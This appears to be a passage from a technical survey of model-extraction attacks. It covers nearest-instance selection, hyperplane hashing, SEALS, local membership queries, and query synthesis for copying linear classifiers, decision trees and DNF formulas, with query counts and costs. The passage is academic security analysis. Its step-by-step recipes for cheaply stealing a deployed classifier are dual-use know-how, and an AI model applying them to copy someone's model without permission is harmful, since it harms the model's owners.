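The size of e depends on the size of the pool and, far more, on the number of dimensions. Suppose the pool follows a standard Gaussian and the synthetic point is at its centre. In two dimensions, the nearest of 1,000 instances is typically about 0.04 away, and the nearest of 1.2 million about 0.001. In 50 dimensions, the number Schumann and Rehbein used, the same increase in pool size reduces the distance only from about 5 to about 4, while an average instance is about 7 from the centre.

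The effect on the boundary distance is smaller, because in 50 dimensions most of any displacement runs along the boundary. If the victim's hyperplane passes through the centre, a displacement of 4 in a random direction changes the distance to it by about 0.45 on average, while a randomly chosen instance would be about 0.8 away. Searching 1.2 million instances for the nearest one therefore produces a query less than twice as close to the boundary as a random instance, even when the synthetic point is exactly on the boundary.

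Uncertainty sampling from the same pool finds an instance almost exactly on the copy's hyperplane. If the copy's normal vector makes an angle θ with the victim's, that instance is on average about 0.8 sin θ from the victim's boundary, which is less than 0.45 once θ falls below about 34 degrees. Nearest-instance selection would therefore find closer queries than uncertainty sampling while the copy is poor and lose this advantage as the copy improves. This fits the slow start of uncertainty sampling on the film reviews. It doesn't explain why the nearest-instance methods had the best scores afterwards, so closeness to the boundary was probably not the only thing that affected the scores. These figures also assume a standard Gaussian, which real sentences don't follow, and data that vary mainly along a few directions have closer neighbours than the figures suggest.

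### Searching for points near a hyperplane

An attacker with a usable copy can avoid the displacement by searching directly for instances near the copy's hyperplane. Uncertainty sampling does this by scanning the whole pool. *Hashing Hyperplane Queries to Near Points with Applications to Large-Scale Active Learning* (Jain, Vijayanarasimhan and Grauman) presents two methods that avoid a full scan. Both use hashing to sort instances into buckets in advance, so the learner has to score only the instances in a few buckets.

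The simpler method draws two random vectors, r and s. Each instance x gets two bits, the signs of ⟨r, x⟩ and ⟨s, x⟩. The copy's normal vector v also gets two bits, the signs of ⟨r, v⟩ and ⟨s, −v⟩. If the angle between x and v is θ in radians, the first bits agree with probability 1 − θ/π and the second with probability θ/π. Both agree with probability

(θ/π)(1 − θ/π) = 1/4 − (θ/π − 1/2)².

A match is most likely when θ is a right angle, which is when x lies on a hyperplane through the origin. Without the minus sign in the second bit, the most likely matches would be instances pointing in the same direction as v, far from the boundary. Joining the bits from several random pairs widens the difference between near and far instances, and using several tables makes the learner less likely to miss a near one.

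The other method represents each input by the products of all pairs of its coordinates. In this larger space, finding the instance closest to a hyperplane becomes an ordinary nearest-neighbour search. The method has stronger accuracy guarantees, but its hash functions take longer to compute.

Jain and colleagues tested both hashing methods on 20,000 newsgroup documents with 61,118 features each. Starting with five labelled examples per class, they chose 300 more. The methods were nearly as accurate as a full scan and chose each example roughly 10 to 100 times faster. On a million small images, the second method chose examples about as close to the hyperplane as a full scan did, in far less time.

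Hashing finds points near the copy's boundary, so the queries will still be poor if the copy is poor. It also doesn't spread the queries along the boundary, which was one aim of Wang and colleagues' synthesis. Jain and colleagues assume a linear classifier and leave nonlinear kernels to future work.

### Restricting the search to neighbours of labelled examples

SEALS, a method by Coleman and colleagues, considers only the k nearest neighbours of each example the learner has already labelled. The learner scores these candidates by uncertainty sampling or another selection rule, queries the best ones, and adds their neighbours to the candidates, which therefore spread outwards from the seed set. SEALS works with many kinds of classifier because it never indexes the boundary.

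The SEALS experiments used rare image classes, starting with 5 positive and 95 negative examples for each class. The table compares uncertainty sampling over the whole pool with uncertainty sampling under SEALS. Mean average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how well the classifier ranks members of a class above other images.

| Pool | Labels per class | Precision, whole pool | Precision, SEALS | Share of pool considered by SEALS |
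|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet, 640,000 images | 2,000 | 0.695 | 0.695 | 6.6% |
| OpenImages, 6.8 million | 2,000 | 0.399 | 0.386 | 0.8% |
| Web images, 10 billion | 1,500 | 0.508 | 0.504 | about 0.1% |

On ImageNet, total time fell from 45 to 12 seconds, and most of that remaining time went on finding neighbours. With 10 billion images, SEALS finished a selection round in seconds on one 24-core machine, while scanning the whole pool took several minutes on a cluster with tens of thousands of cores. Random sampling reached a precision of only 0.436 on ImageNet, so precision depended heavily on which images were labelled but little on whether the search was full or restricted.

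Coleman and colleagues also prove a bound for a slightly modified version when the victim is a halfspace. They assume that any two inputs within a distance δ are neighbours and that the learner has at least d − 1 seeds. Let γ be the largest distance from any of the d − 1 seeds it starts from to the convex hull of the seeds with the opposite label. The learner reaches geometric error ε after a number of queries of the order

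d(γ/δ + log(dδ/(ε min(σ, 1)))),

where σ measures how diverse the seeds are. The first term is the cost of moving from the seeds to the boundary in steps of at most δ. The second is the cost of locating the boundary precisely once the learner is there, and it grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks. The proof treats the pool as a whole convex region with no gaps, so it gives no guarantee for a sparse pool.

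A synthetic point can help with the first term. In the planar example, the negative seed (0, 0) is 2.26 from the boundary. With δ = 0.1, a search that moves from neighbour to neighbour needs at least 22 steps to get within δ of the boundary. The midpoint of the two seeds is 0.57 from the boundary, and computing it takes no queries. An attacker with distant seeds could use nearest-instance selection to get close to the boundary, then search among the neighbours of the instances found there.

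Neighbour searches can also miss parts of a class. Coleman and colleagues found that SEALS worked better when a class's examples formed large connected groups with short paths between them. It did well on "monster truck" and "blackberry" but less well on scattered concepts such as "electric blue" and "meal". Increasing k from 100 to 1,000 on OpenImages raised precision from 0.386 to 0.395, which closed most of the gap. A scattered class could leave an attacker unable to reach whole sections of the victim's boundary from the seed set.

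### Pairs of points and better distances

Nearest-instance selection has a more basic weakness when each query consists of two points. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that shows a user two items and asks which one the user prefers. The user is modelled as an unknown point that is closer to preferred items, so each answer indicates which side of the hyperplane midway between the two items the user is probably on. The method synthesises the most informative pair, centred on the current estimate of the user and aligned with the direction in which that estimate is most uncertain. The two items should be neither too similar nor too different, because people answer both kinds of comparison unreliably.

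If the learner can show only existing items, it could replace each synthetic point with its nearest neighbour, as in earlier work by Wang and colleagues and others. Nadagouda and colleagues accept this for single points but argue that the resulting pair may be unrelated to the synthetic one. The direction of the hyperplane depends on the difference between the two items. If the synthetic points are 2r apart and each moves by up to e, the direction can turn by as much as arcsin(e/r). This is 30 degrees when e is half of r, and once e reaches r the new hyperplane can have any direction.

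Their alternative for data with few dimensions compares whole pairs. Let I be the information that a query provides about the user, z* the best synthetic pair and z a real pair, each written as one long vector. The slope of I is zero at its maximum, so near z* the loss from using z instead is approximately

I(z*) − I(z) ≈ ½ (z* − z)ᵀ M (z* − z),

where M is the negative of the matrix of second derivatives of I at z*. This is half of a squared Mahalanobis distance, in which a displacement counts for more in directions where it costs more information. The learner keeps the fraction of real pairs with the smallest distances, calculates the information for each of these and shows the best. The matrix is expensive to compute in high dimensions, so there the learner filters pairs by how far their midpoint and difference depart from the ideal.

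The gains depended on how dense the data were. In ten dimensions with 500 items, a method based on several nearest neighbours of each point did as well as the Mahalanobis method. With 100 items, it eventually stopped improving, while the Mahalanobis method continued to match an exhaustive search over all pairs in less time. On summaries of Reddit posts in 128 dimensions, the high-dimensional version was about as accurate as the exhaustive search and much faster.

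An ordinary classifier takes one input per query, so the objection about pairs doesn't apply to it directly, but a similar change of distance could still help. Nadagouda and colleagues do not consider this case. When the victim is a halfspace, displacement along the boundary does little harm, while displacement across it may carry the query away. An attacker with a rough estimate v of the normal vector could therefore choose the instance that minimises

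⟨v, x − z⟩² + β‖s‖²,

where s is the part of x − z at right angles to v. Setting β to 1 gives ordinary nearest-instance selection. Setting it to 0 gives uncertainty sampling if z is on the copy's hyperplane, and values in between keep the queries spread out without letting them drift as far from the boundary.

Suppose the pool in the planar example also contained (2.3, 2.3). Ordinary selection would pick this instance because it is 0.42 from (2, 2), while (2.3, 1.5) is 0.58 away. However, (2.3, 2.3) is 0.99 from the boundary, compared with 0.42 for (2.3, 1.5). The attacker can instead use the weighted sum, taking the diagonal between its two seeds as v. With β = 0.1, the sum is 0.18 for (2.3, 2.3) and 0.05 for (2.3, 1.5), so the attacker picks (2.3, 1.5).

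## Querying small changes to real examples

Nearest-instance selection works poorly when the pool has no real instance near the synthetic point. The local membership queries of Awasthi and colleagues avoid this problem, because the learner edits real examples instead of searching for them.

### The local membership query model

In this model, an input is a list of n bits, each recording whether a feature is present. The Hamming distance between two inputs is the number of features on which they differ. A query is r-local if it is within Hamming distance r of an example the learner drew from D.

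A class of functions is learnable with r-local queries, for a given family of distributions, if a single learner meets the PAC condition for every function f in the class and every distribution D in the family. The learner's sample size and running time must be polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. This rules out exponentially many queries but still allows millions, which matters to an attacker who pays for each one.

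When r = 0, the learner can only query its own examples again, so it is an ordinary passive learner. When r = n, it can query any input. Small values of r allow far fewer queries. With 50 features, an example has 50 neighbours at distance 1 and 20,875 within distance 3, out of about 10^15 possible inputs.

Most earlier algorithms for arbitrary queries move much farther from the data. A simple example is Angluin's algorithm for monotone DNF formulas. A DNF formula is an OR of terms, each an AND of conditions on single features. In a monotone formula, every condition requires a feature to be present. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes the algorithm as "walking down the hypercube". The learner takes a positive example and switches off features one at a time, keeping each change only if the label stays positive, until only the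 features of a single term remain. With 50 features and a three-feature term, the walk from a typical random example ends about 23 changes away.

### What a single change can reveal

Even 1-local queries can identify some models exactly. Suppose the victim computes a parity, meaning it outputs 1 when an odd number of the features in some hidden subset are present. Flipping one feature changes the label exactly when that feature is in the subset, so n queries, each flipping a different one of the n features of the same example, identify the whole function.

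The method also tolerates random label errors. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, a comparison of two labels gives the wrong result only when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 18% of the time. Repeating the comparison on several examples and taking the majority result corrects for this. Without queries, learning parities from noisy random examples is a well-known hard problem.

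Awasthi and colleagues also prove that 1-local queries add power, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert). They start with a function whose labels look random to anyone without a secret n-bit key, and add one extra feature. Flipping this feature changes the label exactly when a certain bit of the key is 1, and the rest of the input determines which bit. Each example plus one local query reveals one bit, so on the order of n log n examples reveal the whole key. A passive learner would need two examples that differ only in the extra feature, which it will almost never get.

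A similar construction separates local queries from arbitrary ones. Here the function stores the key's bits at the n inputs that have exactly one feature present. A learner with arbitrary queries can read the key by querying those inputs. Under the uniform distribution, random examples have about n/2 features present, so a learner that can change only a few features of an example cannot reach those inputs.

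### Locally smooth distributions

The main positive results require a condition on D. A distribution is locally α-smooth if

D(x)/D(x′) ≤ α

for every two inputs x and x′ that differ in one feature. The uniform distribution has α = 1. If the features are independent and each is present with probability between 0.2 and 0.8, then α = 4 is enough. Mixtures of locally α-smooth distributions are also locally α-smooth.

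Under this condition, r changes to an example alter its probability by a factor of at most α^r. For r = log₂ n, this bound is n^(log₂ α), which is polynomial in n when α is constant. So an edited example is not vastly rarer than the original, which fits the reason for using local queries.

The proofs mostly use a consequence of the definition, that each feature takes each of its two values with probability between 1/(1 + α) and α/(1 + α), whatever the values of the other features. A set of k features therefore takes any given combination of values with probability between (1/(1 + α))^k and (α/(1 + α))^k. The upper bound makes long conditions rare enough to ignore, and the lower bound makes short ones common enough for the learner to detect.

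Real data can easily violate the condition. If four bits encode a patient's blood group, exactly one of them is 1, so changing any single bit gives a record with probability zero. No finite α works for such data. An attacker could still run the algorithms on it, but the guarantee would not hold.

An attacker also can't confirm smoothness by inspecting a sample, since the definition covers all 2^n inputs. In testable learning, a related framework, the learner must check its assumption about the distribution and may refuse to answer if the check fails. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) gives evidence that queries help little there. The setting is agnostic, so the target need not belong to the class being learned. If a certain noisy-parity problem is hard, no class containing all parities of k features has a testable learner for the uniform distribution that runs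 in n^(o(k)) time, even with arbitrary queries.

### Which classes local queries can learn

Awasthi and colleagues prove results for polynomials, decision trees and DNF formulas. A decision tree tests one feature at each internal node and labels the input by the leaf it reaches. In every row of the table, the number of features the learner changes is at most logarithmic in n and the size of the target, for a fixed error.

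| Target | Data distribution | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials with few terms | Locally α-smooth, α constant | Polynomial |
| Decision trees of depth O(log n) | Locally α-smooth, α constant | Polynomial |
| Decision trees of polynomial size and any depth | Independent features, with probabilities bounded away from 0 and 1 | Polynomial |
| DNF formulas of polynomial size | Uniform | n^(O(log log n)) |

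Passive learners can already learn the decision trees and DNF formulas in n^(O(log n)) time, so local queries help by reducing the running time. For n = 1,000, ignoring the constants in the exponents, n^(log₂ n) is about 10^30 and n^(log₂ log₂ n) is about 10^10. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie*, a 2026 survey, still describes DNF formulas as a class that nobody knows how to learn efficiently from random examples alone.

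The second row is a special case of the first, because a shallow tree is a polynomial with few terms. Take a tree that outputs x₂ if x₁ = 1 and x₃ otherwise. It computes

x₁x₂ + (1 − x₁)x₃ = x₁x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₃,

which has three terms. In general, a tree with t leaves and depth d gives at most t·2^d terms.

This matters for extraction because the learner needs the polynomial's value at each query. If the victim is a two-class tree, its label is that value. If the polynomial takes many different values, the attacker needs numerical outputs, which a victim that returns only labels doesn't provide.

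### Finding the terms of a sparse polynomial

A polynomial over bits can be written as

f(x) = Σ_T c_T ∏_{i∈T} xᵢ,

where each T is a set of features and at most t of the coefficients c_T are non-zero. The learner's main problem is that there are 2^n possible sets T. If it knew which ones mattered, ordinary regression on labelled examples would give the coefficients.

For a set of features S, let f_S be the polynomial formed by taking the terms of f that contain all of S and deleting the features of S from them. The learner can calculate f_S at an example x by trying all 2^|S| settings of the features in S and leaving the others as they are in x. It adds the answers with alternating signs:

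f_S(x) = Σ_b (−1)^(number of zeros in b) f(x with S set to b).

If a term lacks some feature in S, its value doesn't depend on that feature, so its contributions cancel in pairs. A term that contains all of S contributes only when every feature in S is 1, and that setting has a plus sign.

Suppose f = 2x₁x₂ − x₃ and the example is (1, 1, 0). For S = {1, 2}, the learner needs f(1, 1, 0) = 2, f(1, 0, 0) = 0, f(0, 1, 0) = 0 and f(0, 0, 0) = 0. The alternating sum is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2, so x₁ and x₂ share a term. For S = {1, 3}, x₂ stays at 1, and the values are f(1, 1, 1) = 1, f(1, 1, 0) = 2, f(0, 1, 1) = −1 and f(0, 1, 0) = 0. The sum is 1 − 2 + 1 + 0 = 0, so this example gives no evidence of a term containing both x₁ and x₃.

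However, a single example can be misleading. If f = x₁x₂ − x₁x₂x₃, then f_S for S = {1, 2} is 1 − x₃. At an example with x₃ = 1, the sum is zero because the two terms cancel, even though both contain x₁x₂. A non-zero sum isn't necessarily the coefficient of a single term either, because it adds up the coefficients of every term that contains S and whose other features are all present.

Awasthi and colleagues therefore use the alternating sum only to find out which sets matter. Their learner works as follows:

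1. It starts with the empty set.
2. It takes a set it has kept, with fewer than d features, and adds one more feature to form S.
3. It calculates f_S on many random examples and keeps S if f_S is non-zero on at least a share θ of them.
4. When no new set passes, it fits a polynomial to labelled examples by least squares, using only the sets it has kept and limiting the total size of the coefficients.

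For f = 2x₁x₂ − x₃ under the uniform distribution, {1} passes because f_S = 2x₂ is non-zero on half the examples, and {2} passes for the same reason. The set {3} passes because f_S is always −1, and {1, 2} passes because f_S is always 2. The sets {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3} fail because f_S is always zero. Regression on the constant, x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₁x₂ then gives coefficients of 0, 0, 0, −1 and 2. The learner keeps {1} and {2}, although neither is a term of f, because it needs them to reach {1, 2}.

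### Why the procedure works and what it costs

Smoothness enters the proof three times. First, a term with more than d features is non-zero with probability at most (α/(1 + α))^(d+1), so dropping all such terms barely changes f on typical inputs. If B is the largest size of any coefficient, then

d = log(4t³B²/ε) / log((1 + α)/α)

is enough to keep the expected squared error from dropping them below ε.

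Second, the learner must not miss a shorter term. Suppose S is part of a term with at most d features. Then f_S is non-zero with probability at least (1/(1 + α))^(d−|S|+log₂ t), so S passes if θ is below this value. This holds for every subset of the term, so the learner can build the term one feature at a time.

Third, the learner must not keep too many sets. If every term left in f_S has at least d′ features, f_S is non-zero with probability at most t(α/(1 + α))^(d′), so S fails the test when d′ is large enough. Every set that passes is therefore part of a fairly short term of f, and there are only polynomially many such sets.

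Without smoothness, the last step can fail badly. Suppose f is the product of all 50 features, and half the examples have every feature present. On those examples f_S = 1 for every S, so every set passes. With d = 10, the learner would keep more than ten billion sets to find a single term.

In the worst case, the learner needs many answers even for smooth data. For ten terms with coefficients no larger than 1, a squared error of 0.01 and uniform data, the formula gives d = 19. Testing a set of 19 features takes 2^19 = 524,288 answers per example, or about $52 at the Amazon price that Chandrasekaran and colleagues used. The guaranteed share of informative examples can be as low as one in a few million. With α = 4, d rises to 58. A simple victim requires far fewer answers. If none of its terms has more than three features, no set of four features passes the test, so a test never needs more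 than 16 answers per example.

### From shallow trees to DNF formulas

Deep decision trees may have too many terms for this method. When the features are independent, Awasthi and colleagues instead write the target in terms of parities. With labels and features coded as −1 and +1, every function is a weighted sum of parities. Under the uniform distribution, the weight f̂(T), called a Fourier coefficient, is the correlation between the label and the parity of the features in T.

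The learner again builds each set S one feature at a time, querying all settings of the features in S around each example. It now multiplies each label by the parity of S and averages the results to get f_S(x), then keeps S if the mean of f_S(x)² exceeds θ². This mean equals the sum of f̂(T)² over all sets T that contain S, so it is large whenever S is part of a parity with a large weight. For a tree with t leaves, d = log₂(2t²/ε) and θ = ε/(2t) are enough. With 16 leaves and an error of 5%, the learner changes at most 13 features of any example.

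Kushilevitz and Mansour's earlier algorithm groups parities by which of the first k features they include. These groups don't overlap, which limits how many can matter, but isolating a group takes queries that change up to k features, and k can grow to n. Awasthi and colleagues use overlapping groups, so they need another way to limit how many matter. For decision trees, they rely on the absolute values of the Fourier coefficients adding up to at most t. The corresponding bound for DNF formulas is weaker, which is why the exponent contains log log n.

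The output predicts the tree's labels, but it is the sign of a polynomial rather than a tree. An attacker who wants the victim's rules in readable form would still have to find a tree, and *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023) proves that this is intractable in general, even for a learner that can make queries.

The tree-learning algorithms also work if each label is wrong with some fixed probability below one half, even when the oracle gives the same wrong answer each time an input is queried. Random examples from a smooth distribution differ in many features, so the small neighbourhoods around them almost never overlap. The learner then queries each input only once, and the errors behave as if they were independent.

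Agnostic learning is harder. For any constant k, Awasthi and colleagues prove that k-local queries don't expand what is agnostically learnable under the uniform distribution. They map the original inputs to codewords of an error-correcting code that differ from each other in at least 2k + 1 places, so a query within k changes of one codeword can't reach another. A learner with only random examples can answer all such queries itself, using the known label at the codeword and a coin flip elsewhere. An attacker who doesn't know the victim model's type faces the agnostic problem, though the proof doesn't cover queries with log n changes.

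### How close these queries come to the boundary

These algorithms don't search for the decision boundary, so they resemble Wang and colleagues' method only in staying near the data. Most local queries can be far from the boundary. Suppose the victim has 10,001 features and outputs 1 when more than half are present. Under the uniform distribution, the number present has a standard deviation of about 50, while log₂ n is only about 13. Roughly four in five random examples are more than 13 changes from the boundary, and every query within 13 changes of such an example returns the same label as the example. For a two-class victim, an alternating sum can be non-zero only if the label changes among the settings tried, so a large share of the queries may only confirm that certain features don't matter near the example.

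Bisecting between two examples usually doesn't produce local queries. Two random inputs with n = 50 binary features differ in about 25 of them, so an input halfway between them is about 12 changes from each, while log₂ n is only about 6. An attacker who wants queries that are both local and near the boundary could bisect between unusually similar examples of opposite classes, if the seed set contains any.

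Being near the boundary doesn't guarantee an informative query either. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (2025) studies learners that receive, along with an example, the closest input with the opposite label. One class it covers is decision lists, which are sequences of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies sets the label. The paper shows that when closeness means Hamming distance, learning decision lists on m features still has a sample complexity of at least 2^(m−2) − 1. For 20 features the bound is 262,143, even though every contrastive example lies right at the boundary.

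### Learning without assumptions about the data

In *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries*, Bary-Weisberg, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2020) study learning with local queries when D may be any distribution. Their positive result covers DNF formulas for which at least 1/n of the examples satisfying each term are "evident" for that term. An example is evident for a term if it satisfies only that term and no single change to the example makes that term false and another true.

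The learner takes each positive example and flips its n features one at a time. It builds a term from only the features whose flips turn the label negative, each with the value it has in the example. This recovers the term exactly whenever the example is evident. Other examples may give wrong terms, so the learner tests all the candidates on a second labelled sample and discards any that label a negative example positive.

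Take the formula "(x₁ and x₂) or (not x₁ and x₃)" with four features. At (1, 1, 0, 0), flipping x₁ or x₂ makes the label negative, while flipping x₃ or x₄ leaves it positive, so the learner recovers "x₁ and x₂". At (1, 1, 1, 0), flipping x₁ satisfies the second term, so the label stays positive. The learner then records just "x₂", which it discards once it sees a negative example with x₂ = 1, such as (0, 1, 0, 0).

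This is perhaps the most practical of the local-query algorithms for an attacker. With 50 features and one evident example for each of ten terms, 500 queries are enough to recover the entire formula. The attacker doesn't know which examples are evident, but can check the candidate terms against labels it already has.

Without queries, the same problem is at least as hard as learning decision trees, which researchers believe is hard. To prove this, Bary-Weisberg and colleagues turn each leaf labelled 1 into a term, so that every positive input satisfies exactly one term, and then include every feature twice. Moving from one term to another then takes at least two changes, which makes every positive example evident. A passive learner for these formulas would therefore also learn decision trees.

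Their negative results cover many more classes. One is finite automata, machines that read an input bit by bit, move between a finite number of states and label the input by the state they end in. Angluin showed in 1987 that automata are efficiently learnable with arbitrary queries. Bary-Weisberg and colleagues show that if automata were efficiently learnable for every distribution with up to n^0.99 changes per query, they would also be efficiently learnable without queries. Several standard assumptions imply that learning automata without queries is hard, so learning them with local queries is probably hard too.

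The argument again relies on copying features. If each of n features appears n² times, every real example consists of blocks of identical bits. A query with fewer than n² changes cannot flip a whole block, so it either matches the original example or contains a block with mixed bits. Bary-Weisberg and colleagues construct a target that labels every input with a mixed block positive, and show that a modest-sized automaton can compute it. The learner therefore knows the answer to every local query in advance. The same construction works for DNF formulas.

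For decision trees and sparse polynomials, they prove the weaker result that a constant number of changes doesn't help. In that proof, the target takes a majority vote over several copies of each feature, so a local query always returns the label of the original example. This is consistent with the positive results of Awasthi and colleagues, because a distribution with copied features gives probability zero to any input whose copies disagree, and so isn't locally smooth. A milder version of the problem could arise in practice if a patient's record contains the same fact in several fields and the attacker edits only one of them.

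Another way to avoid assumptions about D is to query only the instances already at hand. In *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* (2026), the learner has N fixed points with d features and must find every label. The paper proves that 2^(O(k))(d + log N) queries are enough if a decision tree with k leaves produced the labels. An attacker with a large pool could label all of it with few extra queries, provided the tree is small, since the bound grows exponentially with the number of leaves. Labelling the pool doesn't by itself determine the tree's labels elsewhere.

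### Copies that must also be right near the data

Some attackers need more than low generalisation error. A spammer who uses the copy to disguise a message wants it to agree with the victim on edited messages as well as ordinary ones. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) studies robust error, which reflects this need. It is the probability that at most ρ changes can turn a random example into an input on which the learned and true functions disagree.

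Gourdeau and colleagues prove that robust learning can still require exponentially many examples or queries when the learner can make local queries. Their result covers conjunctions, which are ANDs of conditions on single features, with uniformly distributed data. With 2^ρ random examples and 2^(ρ−1) local queries, every learner still has a constant expected robust error on some conjunctions. For ρ = 20, that is about a million examples and half a million queries.

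The hard conjunctions have 2ρ conditions. For ρ = 10, only about one random input in a million satisfies all 20 conditions, so a copy that always answers "negative" has almost no generalisation error. But a random input meets about half of the conditions, so ten changes are often enough to satisfy the rest, and the copy mislabels the resulting input. The learner has trouble correcting this error because almost every query returns a negative label, which rules out very few of the possible conjunctions. The proof doesn't depend on the query radius, so arbitrary queries fail for the same reason.

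The bound assumes that the learner's examples come from the uniform distribution. An attacker with one positive example could avoid it by flipping each of the n features in turn, because a flip makes the label negative exactly when the conjunction includes that feature. One labelled example of the rare class can therefore replace a very long search, as it can for a rare interval on a line.

For decision trees, high accuracy may be enough to ensure robustness. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, proves that if two decision trees agree closely enough on data from a locally smooth distribution, their robust error is also small for up to log n changes to the input. Gourdeau notes a possible connection to the tree-learning results of Awasthi and colleagues. The theorem requires both functions to be trees, but Awasthi and colleagues' learner generally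 outputs the sign of a polynomial. For trees of logarithmic depth, the learner can recover the target exactly, so its output also matches the target near the data.

Gourdeau and colleagues introduce local equivalence queries to overcome the limits of membership queries. The learner submits its current hypothesis and one of its examples, and the oracle checks whether the hypothesis is correct on every input within λ changes of that example. If it isn't, the oracle returns an input that the hypothesis gets wrong.

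This helps for arbitrary distributions only if λ is at least as large as ρ. Suppose no example has any features present, λ = 2 and ρ = 3. The conjunctions "x₁ and x₂ and x₃" and "x₄ and x₅ and x₆" are both negative on every input within two changes of an example, so no number of queries can distinguish them, yet they disagree on some inputs three changes away. When λ = ρ, conjunctions are robustly learnable for every distribution, using on the order of (1/ε)(n + log(1/δ)) examples and queries. Gourdeau and colleagues also obtain bounds for halfspaces with a margin, using the counterexamples to update the hypothesis.

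A victim model doesn't answer equivalence queries, so the attacker would have to simulate them. Checking every input within three changes of a 50-feature example takes 20,875 queries, and checking within five changes takes about 2.4 million. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest searching for counterexamples instead, as an adversary would. This takes fewer queries, but finding no disagreement doesn't prove that none exists.

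## Comparison with queries synthesised without data

An attacker with no examples can copy a halfspace with few queries, so query synthesis without data, often called de novo synthesis, is the baseline that any method using real examples has to beat. Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran two such algorithms as attacks, both of which assume that the victim's hyperplane passes through the origin.

### Halving the set of consistent models

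After a few answers, many halfspaces still fit all the labels. Learning theorists call the set of their normal vectors the version space. The ideal query would halve this set whichever label came back, as binary search halves an interval. But in many dimensions the version space is a patch of the unit sphere with many edges, and finding a cut that halves it exactly takes too much computation.

Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2015), in *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis*, approximate the version space with the largest ellipsoid that contains only consistent vectors. The ellipsoid has a centre μ, which is a unit vector, and a matrix Σ that describes its shape and size. Every vector in it agrees with the label y of a query x exactly when

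y⟨x, μ⟩ ≥ √(xᵀΣx).

For a query of length 1, the left side is the distance from the centre to the plane that separates vectors giving x a positive label from those giving it a negative one. The right side is how far the ellipsoid extends towards that plane. Finding the largest ellipsoid that satisfies this condition for all past queries is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve.

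The next query is the unit vector x that maximises xᵀΣx subject to ⟨x, μ⟩ = 0. The constraint places the query on the estimated decision boundary, and any query there cuts the ellipsoid in half. Maximising xᵀΣx makes the cut run across the longest direction that the constraint allows, along which the victim's normal vector is most uncertain.

Cutting in other directions can waste many queries. Suppose the ellipsoid extends 1 unit from its centre in one direction and 0.01 in another. Ten cuts across the short direction reduce its volume about a thousandfold, but the normal vector could still be wrong by almost 1 unit in the long direction.

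The experiments compared this spectral method with a version of uncertainty sampling that queries random points on the current copy's hyperplane. With 25 features, the spectral method reached a geometric error of 0.0001 with less than 3% of the queries that uncertainty sampling needed. The plotted runs stop at 1,000 queries, so the 3% figure presumably relies on longer runs or extrapolation. Both methods query points on the estimated boundary, so the spectral method needs fewer queries because it chooses where on the boundary to query. Wang and colleagues' strategy takes sideways steps in random directions, so those steps may be inefficient in the same way as uncertainty sampling.

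In experiments with 25, 50 and 75 features, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that the error after m queries was about e^(−m/2d), so reaching an error of ε takes about 2d ln(1/ε) queries. Each answer adds a constraint, which increases the computation needed to choose the next query. With 200 features and 5,000 past queries, choosing the next one took 35 seconds, even with a simplified ellipsoid whose axes were parallel to the feature axes.

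Each experiment started with one positive and one negative example, but an attacker can find these without data. If the hyperplane passes through the origin, any input x and its negative −x have opposite labels unless they lie on the boundary. If the hyperplane is elsewhere, the same method works with inputs far enough from the origin, provided the service accepts them.

### Solving one plane at a time

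Chen and colleagues avoid the optimisation problem with dimension coupling, which finds the normal vector through d − 1 searches, each in a plane. Suppose the victim's normal vector is (2/7, 3/7, 6/7). The attacker first sends queries whose third feature is zero. The third weight has no effect on their labels, so the labels depend only on the direction of (2, 3), which is 56.3 degrees from the first axis.

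The victim labels (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) positive, so the angle is between 0 and 90 degrees. The attacker then queries a vector at right angles to the middle of this range, and the label shows that the angle is above 45 degrees. The next label shows that it is below 67.5 degrees. Each label halves the range, as in binary search.

Once the range is small enough, the attacker treats the direction of (2, 3, 0) as a single axis and pairs it with the third feature's axis. A search in the plane of these two axes finds an angle of 59.0 degrees, which completes the normal vector. With more features, the attacker keeps merging two axes at a time until one vector is left.

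Small errors in early searches carry over into later ones. Chen and colleagues prove that the final error is at most 5ε(d − 1) if each search is accurate to within ε ≤ 5/18. Without noise, each search takes log₂(π/ε) queries, rounded up. For d = 64 features and a final error of 0.0001, each search must be accurate to about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which takes 24 queries, so 63 × 24 = 1,512 queries are certain to be enough.

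In noise-free tests with 25 and 50 features, dimension coupling had a lower error than the spectral method for the same number of queries. It also ran about a thousand times faster.

### Measured query counts

Chandrasekaran and colleagues used both algorithms to copy linear classifiers trained on standard data sets. The largest victim model classified images of handwritten digits using 64 features. The spectral method needed 700 queries to reach a geometric error of 0.001 and 900 to reach 0.0001. At Amazon's price, 900 queries cost $0.09. The algorithm always finished in under two minutes.

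There is little room for improvement, because q labels can distinguish at most 2^q models. Each copy is within 0.0001 of only a tiny part of the sphere of possible normal vectors, and covering the sphere in 64 dimensions takes about 2^841 such parts. An attack that guarantees this error for every possible victim therefore needs about 841 labels, however it chooses its queries.

Seed examples with known victim labels can replace some of these queries. If the seed set can train a copy with a geometric error of 0.01, reducing the error another hundredfold still takes about 420 labels by the same argument. The seeds therefore save roughly half the queries, worth about four cents, but a passive learner would need thousands of labelled examples to reach an error of 0.01. For linear victims that accept any input, saving queries is a weak reason to collect data.

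Lowd and Meek's line-search attack did worse. On the breast cancer data, the spectral method reached an error of 0.0001 with 400 queries, while Lowd and Meek's attack ended with an error of 0.162, an angle of about 9 degrees, after 970 queries (according to the text of Chandrasekaran and colleagues' paper) or 940 (according to its table). On the digits, it ended with an error of 0.665, or about 39 degrees, after 1,879 queries. It needs more queries when one of the victim's weights is very small, because the attacker has to search farther along that feature. The attack was not designed to minimise geometric error, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge.

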